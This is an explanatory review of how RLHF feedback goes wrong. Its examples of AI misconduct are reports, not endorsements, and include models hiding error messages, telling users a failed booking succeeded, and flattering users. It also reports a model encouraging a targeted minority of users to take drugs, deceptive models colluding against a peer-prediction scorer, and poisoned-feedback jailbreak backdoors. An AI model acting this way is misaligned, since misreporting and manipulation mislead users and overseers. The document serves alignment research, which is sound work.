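The best-studied case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it worse. Suppose a user has the wrong date for a tax deadline. The starting model agrees with the user 20 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects the mistake. Raters find agreement pleasant, so the reward model scores it 0.5 points higher than correction. Under the usual RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds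 of agreement by

exp(β × 0.5).

Here β (beta) measures how hard the developer optimises, and it rises as the penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens. After training, the model agrees 29 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 65 per cent if β is 4. A starting model that gives the right date a higher probability changes less. One that agrees only 1 per cent of the time at first reaches 7 per cent if β is 4.

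The half-point gap comes from comparisons between agreeing and correcting responses. Shapira and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data that fits the Bradley–Terry model, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when the average logarithm of its odds of winning is above zero. For example, if agreement wins 60 per cent of the votes in three pairs and 30 per cent in a fourth, the average is 0.09 and agreement scores higher. If its share in the fourth pair falls to 10 per cent, the average is −0.25 and correction scores higher. A few cases in which raters strongly object to a false statement can therefore outweigh many in which they mildly like it.

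Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share the mistake.

### Deceptive inflation

Raters may also lack the information to judge well. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what a model did and have to guess the rest. They compare the true value of the model's behaviour with its apparent value, which is what the rater expects it to be worth given what they can see. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. A model shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference model, if it has both

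- a higher average overestimation error
- a higher average apparent value.

The reference is usually the model that is truly best. The definition doesn't require the model to intend anything.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. Installation works half the time. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the installation failed and an 80 per cent chance that the assistant never tried, so the rater values an empty log at −1.2.

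| Assistant's behaviour | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.2 |

Hiding errors lowers the true value by 0.5 but raises the apparent value by 1.9, so training favours it even though the rater is honest and somewhat suspicious. The advantage would disappear only if the rater believed that at least 83 per cent of empty logs conceal a failure.

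Lang and colleagues proved that if RLHF rejects the truly best model in favor of a worse one, the preferred model shows deceptive inflation, "overjustification" or both. Overjustification means giving up true value to stop raters from underestimating the model, for example by printing a long log that nobody wants. The result, which also covers DPO, assumes unlimited comparisons and raters whose observations depend only on what happened.

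A developer who knows exactly what raters believe when they see each log can correct for those beliefs. In four simulated cases, this correction led to the best behaviour three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. But real raters' beliefs are hard to specify and differ from person to person. Some preferences also can't be learned from any number of ratings, because different behaviours can produce the same log. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors.

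### Why more raters don't correct a shared mistake

Suppose each rating is the response's true quality, plus 1 point that every rater adds for confident prose, plus a personal error of typically 2 points in either direction. The average of 100 ratings has a random error of about 0.2 points, but it is still 1 point too high. A median or majority vote has the same problem, and the Dawid–Skene method can make it worse by giving more weight to raters who agree with the rest.

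Errors can also be partly shared. If ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two judges' errors, n judges provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, a panel of any size with that correlation would be worth less than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, or 51 in total, although unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item. The earlier figure of 98 per cent accuracy for a panel of nine assumed unrelated errors, so it is too optimistic for panels like this one.

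Choosing more varied judges doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors, except that model family mattered on one dataset, UltraFeedback. Even there, the ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.4 independent ones.

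### What happened when people judged the trained models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people than at the task itself. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For the programs, the reward depended on passing each program's two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks people tended to make.

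The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. After RLHF, they approved the models' work more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
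|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models made mistakes that were harder to spot. One invented more plausible evidence, and the other wrote tangled programs that passed the tests the judges tried but failed more thorough ones. Laziness doesn't explain the change, since the judges used the full three minutes on answers from before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

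In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the story questions. The code cut the stories to roughly a tenth of their average length, leaving too little text to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions, and it didn't give the reward model the stories. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could improve little besides the persuasiveness of the model's writing.

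They repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Wen told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full stories either, but the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

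Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment, the human judgements or the training with the specialised reward model. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models therefore stands, but for story questions it applies to training in which almost nothing rewarded correct answers. The programming result is less affected, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

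### Training on users' reactions

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are easier to exploit than hired raters, because the model usually has some information about the person who will judge it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users reacted badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, which is the same form of deceptive inflation as hiding the installation error.

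In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2 per cent rewarded encouragement to give in. The model learned to recognise this minority from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A model can't do this if it doesn't know who will rate it, so with hired raters it can use only tactics that raise its average rating across the pool.

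Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm in two ways.

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour hardly decreased, although the model scored better on standard safety tests.
- **Filtering conversations.** A second AI model removed conversations that it considered harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the result and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

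Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the changes. The 2 per cent figure shows that a model can learn to treat even a small group of users differently. It doesn't show how many real people react this way, because the users were language models following instructions.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

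OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

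The checks before release had a similar weakness, because measuring users' approval can't reveal that training has made a model favor pleasing answers too heavily. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured their clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions.

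OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the effect of each change, so the explanation doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

Shapira and colleagues made a more controlled measurement of other models. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each one, they produced 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

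They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. With more responses to choose from, the one they kept agreed with users' mistakes more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make a model more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points when a model agrees with a false belief, just enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the tax example, the deduction would be 0.5 points. They proved that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it in training. The correction requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, and a model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

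### Scoring an answer by what it reveals about other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid asking whether an answer looks good. They adapt peer prediction from human raters to the language models that write the answers. Several models, called participants, answer the same question, and a separate and possibly much weaker model tries to predict what they wrote. Each calculation involves three roles:

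- The **source** is the participant whose answer receives the score.
- The **target** is another participant, whose answer the weak model tries to predict.
- The **expert** is the weak model. It estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer.

The source's score is the sum, over all targets t and experts j, of

log Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pⱼ(Aₜ),

where Aₛ is the source's answer, Aₜ is the target's, and Pⱼ is expert j's estimate. The formula resembles the one that Lu and colleagues use for written reviews. The source earns points if its answer makes the target's answer easier to predict, and loses points if its answer is misleading. If the expert's probability for the target's answer drops from 2 to 1 per cent, for example, the source loses about 0.7.

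Participants take turns as source and target. They earn nothing as targets, but they don't know which role an answer will be used for. The developer then pairs the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one and trains on the pairs with DPO.

The method depends on good answers being more useful than poor ones for predicting what other models will write. A model that understands a tricky problem can often show where others will go wrong, so its answer helps the expert predict both right and wrong answers. A poor answer is less useful for predicting what a better-informed model will write.

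### Two theorems about honesty

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher average payoff for anyone. The developer doesn't need to know these beliefs. The experts also need a reason to be honest, so they receive their own score, log Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) + log Pⱼ(Aₜ), which is highest on average when they state their true probabilities.

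A model is honest here if it reports its own belief unchanged, even if that belief is wrong. As under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, participants could earn as much by all swapping their answers as by being honest, provided the experts knew about the swap.

Models trained on different data are unlikely to share all their beliefs. The second theorem lets beliefs vary, provided that each participant's and expert's beliefs are an independent draw from the same population. It also requires two limits. I is the most that one answer can change the log probability of another under anyone's beliefs, and L is the largest difference between two sets of beliefs in the log probability of any answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε on average by being dishonest while the others are honest, if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

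(16(I + L) / ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. The proof uses a variant of the score that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

If I + L is 2, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the developer needs about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the same limits would require about 1.6 million of each. The theorem shows that a large and varied pool can make up for differences in belief, but its guarantee doesn't apply to the handful of models in the experiments.

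In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) show that if AI agents have distinct beliefs about one another, a developer can in theory obtain any feasible outcome by scoring each agent's reports about the others. They treat this "peer discipline" as a benchmark because it relies on rewards of unlimited size and on fine details of the agents' beliefs.

### Restoring a deceptive model's accuracy

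Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including maths, medicine, law and philosophy. All had known answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many as each participant.

Fine-tuning a model on 50,000 deceptive answers made it deceptive and lowered its accuracy. Training it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers then restored most of the lost accuracy. Training instead on grades that an AI judge gave each answer directly worked less well, both with SmolLM as the judge and with a judge of 7 billion parameters.

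The result is impressive for such a small expert, but the task was easier than preventing inflation in ordinary training. The model knew many of the right answers before the researchers taught it to deceive, and three of the four participants were honest. Training an ordinary Llama model on the same kind of score had little effect on its accuracy.

### Weaker experts, better detection

In other tests, each participant was either honest or instructed to deceive, and Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the two. The participants had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Peer prediction resisted deception better as the participants became larger relative to the expert. It still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size, while AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times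 their own size.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of a case alone, so an informant's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror depends on the testimony, so a truthful informant helps more and a lying one does more harm. The gap between honest and deceptive sources' scores is therefore wider when the expert is weaker.

Qiu and colleagues found the same trend when the participants came from different model families, and when the deceptive participant was the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF. Qiu and colleagues present that model as a realistic case of deception, but Chandna and colleagues found faults in its training that weaken this claim.

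The pattern was less regular for individual pairs of models. An expert with 3 billion parameters ranked the honest participant above the deceptive one on only 44 per cent of questions when both participants had 7 billion, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. An expert with 7 billion parameters did so on 81 per cent of questions when the participants had only 1.5 billion. The developer therefore has to try several experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, instead of choosing the smallest.

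Detecting deception is also different from recognising correct answers. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

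Peer prediction did better with small experts, but the largest judge had the highest correlation overall. All the correlations are low partly because answers are either right or wrong, while scores vary continuously. When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores and accuracy within each field, the correlation was about 0.8 for mathematics and biology, close to zero for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The method therefore works best where answers involve reasoning that a developer can often check by other means.

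### Cost and relative scores

Peer prediction took 20 to 80 hours on a single graphics processor to score two participants of 8 billion parameters on about 37,000 questions, using one expert of 7 billion. An AI judge of the same size needed 10 to 30 hours to grade one such participant. Peer prediction also needs more computing as the pool grows, because the expert has to process every pair of participants. With one expert, going from 4 to 40 participants raises the number of calculations per question from 16 to 1,600.

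The scores depend on which other models took part. A developer can use them to check whether a new version is better than the last, but not whether either is good enough to release. Qiu and colleagues suggest combining many comparisons into ratings like those used in chess. This would put models on a common scale, but a high rating would still mean only that a model does better than the others.

### When most participants are wrong

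Neither theorem covers participants who deceive together. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four Llama-3.1-8B participants they instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored lower than honest ones when only one was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. Training on the scores from the cases with two or three would make the models more deceptive.

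A smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, did better. Honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Even then, a deceptive participant could generally raise its score by becoming honest if the others didn't change. Qiu and colleagues consider protection against collusion an open problem.

Models that independently make the same mistake can have a similar effect. Suppose most participants believe the same wrong date for a tax deadline. A source that states this date might raise the expert's probability for another participant's wrong answer from 5 to 50 per cent and earn 2.3 points. A source that gives only the right date might lower it to 2 per cent and lose 0.9 points. To earn points from the mistaken majority, the second source would also have to explain why others are likely to get the date wrong. Training on these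 scores could therefore reinforce the shared error, and adding participants who share it would strengthen the effect.

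## What raters do in practice: carelessness, AI-written answers and deliberate manipulation

The remedy for bad ratings depends on their cause. Paying for effort helps if raters skip the work, and using the median rating helps if they exaggerate, but neither helps if they have no opinion. Researchers have measured each of these problems, though mostly in different groups doing different tasks.

### Where the 20 per cent figure comes from

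Papers on preference data often state that more than 20 per cent of labels are "noisy", meaning wrong. Liu and colleagues cite four papers for this figure. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, give a range of 20 to 40 per cent. Their table of sources includes the same four papers, all for how often a reward model disagreed with human labels. These figures measure how badly a model predicted people's choices, not how often people were wrong. For example, *SLiC-HF* (2023) reports a model that was right 73 per cent of the time when predicting which of two summaries people preferred. The other 27 per cent appears in the table as noise, although the mistakes may have been the model's.

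Only one row of the table concerns human raters, with a rate of 19 to 37 per cent. It comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people compared answers from six language models. Gao, Alon and Metzler call them crowd workers, but most were graduate students, chosen as more skilled than the average crowd worker. Any two of them agreed 63 per cent of the time if ties were counted and 81 per cent if they were left out, so the table's range is the rate at which they disagreed.

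A disagreement rate is not an error rate, even if every question has a right answer. If each rater is wrong with probability e, and their errors are unrelated, two raters disagree with probability

2e(1 − e).

This equals 19 per cent when e is about 11 per cent. Raters who guessed on 21 per cent of the pairs and got the rest right would produce the same result. The error rate is lower if some of the disagreement is honest, but it could be higher if raters share mistakes.

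The same study gives a rough idea of how firm the verdicts were. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. They found it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 per cent. Some of those willing to switch had presumably made a mistake, while others may have had only a weak preference or deferred to the AI.

Much of the disagreement between raters has causes other than error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 random examples of sharp disagreement from each of two datasets. Raters differed over how a response should be organised, matters of taste, whether the model should have refused to answer, and which of two refusals was better. The standard version of one of the datasets, HelpSteer2, leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so developers who use it never see these cases.

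The true error rate matters because additional errors do more damage when the rate is already high. Gao, Alon and Metzler trained small language models on simulated labels with different amounts of noise. Below 30 per cent noise, 10 more points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the original model by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong. However, the simulated errors did not consistently favour any feature, such as length, so the results don't show how much harm raters would do if they all took the same shortcut.

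### Signs of carelessness

Several recent studies used simple checks to see whether people were paying attention. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants to choose between two responses to a query, and discarded 151 of 972 judgements (16 per cent) because of missing answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), raters in an experiment on labelling conversations failed 11.6 per cent of the questions that tested basic understanding.

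These rates are too uncertain to use as estimates of free-riding, because a conscientious rater can misread a question, while someone careless who guesses on everything difficult can still pass easy checks.

Working conditions can also produce carelessness. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among data workers' complaints. A rater who has too little time for each item, or doesn't know what counts as a good answer, will produce poor labels even if the pay rewards accuracy.

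### Raters without a settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people recruited through Prolific rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. They attributed four cases to problems such as confusion or careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view.

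The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the breakdown doesn't show how common such changes are. It also depends on how they interpreted each case. They can't tell from the record whether someone had no opinion about a greeting or moved the slider without reading.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items (20 per cent) received scores at least 15 points apart from the same person. This is a better estimate of how often raters are inconsistent than the 55 per cent an appendix gives for about 44,000 pairs. The appendix appears to require only that the prompts were similar, and a consistent person may well give different scores to different answers.

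PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, though nobody rated the same prompt twice. In 17 per cent of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

### What the 18.6 per cent result means

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts in PluriHarms. They divided the raters into more and less consistent halves, then repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the whole group. The majority's verdict depended on whether most of the five rated a prompt above or below 50.

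Compared with draws from the whole group, the consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and the inconsistent half did so on 11. The published figure seems to add the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent. Removing the inconsistent half alone changed the verdict on 11.3 per cent.

Ordinary data would probably show fewer reversals, because Li, Mire and colleagues chose borderline prompts. They aimed for 64 per cent of the prompts to fall in the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in the average can reverse a majority. Small samples can also produce reversals by chance. If 55 per cent of people consider a prompt harmful, two random groups of five will reach opposite majority verdicts 48 per cent of the time. Repeating the draws should average out much of this chance variation, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not compare their results with removing half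 the raters at random.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random group of the rater's scores.

A low ratio counts as consistent. But the prompts in PluriHarms range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater who notices differences within a theme can get a high ratio, while someone who rates everything on a sensitive topic as harmful can get a low one. This might partly explain why the consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

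Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain their raters' inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't screen these raters out in advance. No one has tested whether removing them would improve a trained model.

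In two smaller retests, raters' consistency varied with the question. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested reward models only on those marked "much better". In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But the correlation between different people's ratings of overall similarity was only 0.47. These raters had stable views that differed from one another's, which carelessness can't explain. Similarity is a more concrete question than preference, though, so people may find it easier to answer consistently.

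### When raters see a model's suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues tested how an AI's suggestions change people's labels. They recruited 410 people through Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, choosing whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form. The table gives the main results for the New York excerpts.

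| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels also chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels also chosen by all five people | 8% | 28 to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, judged by the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 although its labels hadn't changed, because the researchers graded it against labels from people who had shifted towards its answers. Llama 3.1's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people saw its suggestions.

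The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Without them, "basing decisions on data" was one of the rarest themes, applying to 4 of the 200 excerpts. The count was 19 with GPT-4's suggestions as plain text.

Carelessness doesn't seem to account for this. People with suggestions took at least as long as those without, though they also answered an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They failed the tests of understanding about as often and reported more confidence in their answers. A developer who looked only at speed, confidence and agreement among raters would have concluded that the suggestions improved the work.

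Some of the labels may have been better, since untrained people can overlook themes that a model finds. The experiment had no correct answers to test this against. The labels also recorded themes rather than preferences between responses, and the participants had no financial reason to accept suggestions quickly.

### How many crowd workers use chatbots

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for hidden chatbot use among 250 people who took a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They relied on participants' admissions and on signs of copying questions from the survey or pasting answers into it. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks.

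The Prolific figure is only four people out of 50, so the true rate could be between about 3 and 19 per cent. Some people may write their own answers in another program and paste them in, and others may use a chatbot without leaving traces. On Mechanical Turk, 41 per cent of participants had closely related internet addresses, which could mean a few people ran many accounts.

The people flagged took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Only 67 per cent of those flagged answered a simple reading question correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the others, even though all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. The researchers suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading.

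Preventing chatbot use didn't necessarily produce careful work. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, their lower-bound estimate of chatbot use fell to 27.5 per cent, but 29 per cent of responses were now irrelevant or gave answers like "yes" to open questions. Many of these workers seem to have used chatbots to avoid effort, and to have found another way to avoid it when chatbots became inconvenient. On Prolific, where the researchers only asked people not to use AI, they flagged nobody.

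In a larger study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents that complete a whole survey with little or no human involvement. They selected five tests that ordinary AI agents often failed and people seldom did. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one test. The rate on Prolific was 6 per cent, which is not clearly different from the in-person rate. It was 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk and between 9 and 20 per cent on five other platforms.

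The suspected AI answers also raised the average rating of how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues doubt that many agents escaped detection. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed them, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. That argument is weaker for commercial rating, where pay can be much higher. A rater paid $50 an hour would earn almost $19 in the 22.5 minutes the agent took.

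Higher estimates often depend on weaker evidence. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 per cent of people in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but Xu and Malkin found that a single copy or paste is common and proves little. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen AI-written ones, but many of the signs they relied on were subjective or hard to verify.

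None of these studies measures chatbot use among people who compare responses for RLHF. They involve surveys with written answers, which can contain traces of AI, whereas a rater who chooses between A and B leaves no text to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues use a score for such choices that they correct for a chatbot's answers, but they tested it on simulated cheaters. Because platforms differ, it is also unsafe to apply any one of these rates to a commercial workforce.

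### Reports from commercial raters

In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), in the technology publication 404 Media, reported that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI's models for using AI to do it. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. One of them said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that many had been caught.

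Mercor, a company that supplies some of these raters, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The rules for reviewing other contractors' work forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and require reviewers to judge the overall pattern. Reviewers may therefore miss people who use AI carefully and wrongly suspect people who write like a chatbot.

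Some workers told New Scientist that using AI for the work was widespread and blamed low pay and projects that end without warning, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. One first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was afraid of losing her income, and later used it for most of the work. Another said that only the most careless people get caught. Higher pay for accurate work might have discouraged some of these workers from using AI, but it could have given the worker who feared losing her income even more reason to consult a chatbot.

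These accounts show that the problem exists and that companies act on it, but not how common it is. Some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, and the reporters heard from only a few, who may have agreed to talk because they had something to report.

One contractor, who had worked for several companies, told 404 Media that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response, and that they felt guilty about doing this kind of work. Picking the worst response is deliberate misreporting, but the contractor didn't describe trying to make the model favour any particular view, and doubted that the false ratings made much difference.

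### Attempts to change the result

The clearest evidence that people can gain from casting false votes comes from public leaderboards, which rank language models by visitors' votes. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor compares two answers without knowing which models wrote them. A high rank is good publicity, so a model's developer or supporters have a motive to cheat.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues estimated that about a thousand dishonest votes could change a model's position if the site had no special defences. They tested this in an offline simulation. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Rui Min, Tianyu Pang and colleagues used about 1.7 million past votes and found that adding hundreds of dishonest ones could be enough to improve a model's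 rank. Both studies show what an attacker could do, but neither identified an actual attack.

The site can make false votes more expensive or easier to detect by requiring visitors to log in, limiting how often they can vote, blocking automated traffic and looking for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on such measures and concluded that they would make an attack considerably more expensive.

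Careless votes can distort a ranking too. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal found that if 10 per cent of votes were bad, a model could move by up to five places, whether the bad votes came from people who didn't care or from people trying to promote a model. A distorted ranking alone therefore doesn't show which kind of voter caused it.

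Other researchers have corrupted training data themselves to test the effects. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied a dishonest rater who wants the trained model to obey harmful requests under certain conditions. Corrupting 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to mislead the reward model, but affecting the final model took about 5 per cent. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Tim Baumgärtner and colleagues found that corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of a dataset could make a model mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably.

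One hired rater would struggle to corrupt that much of the data. If 10,000 contractors contribute equally, each supplies 0.01 per cent of the data, so corrupting 5 per cent would take 500 of them working together. The attackers in these experiments could also insert their own text, whereas many raters can only choose between responses the developer supplies. The danger is greater when a dataset is small, anyone can contribute, or one person controls many accounts. Developers can limit how much data comes from any one source, check contributors' identities, and look for groups of labels that have an unusual effect on the reward model.

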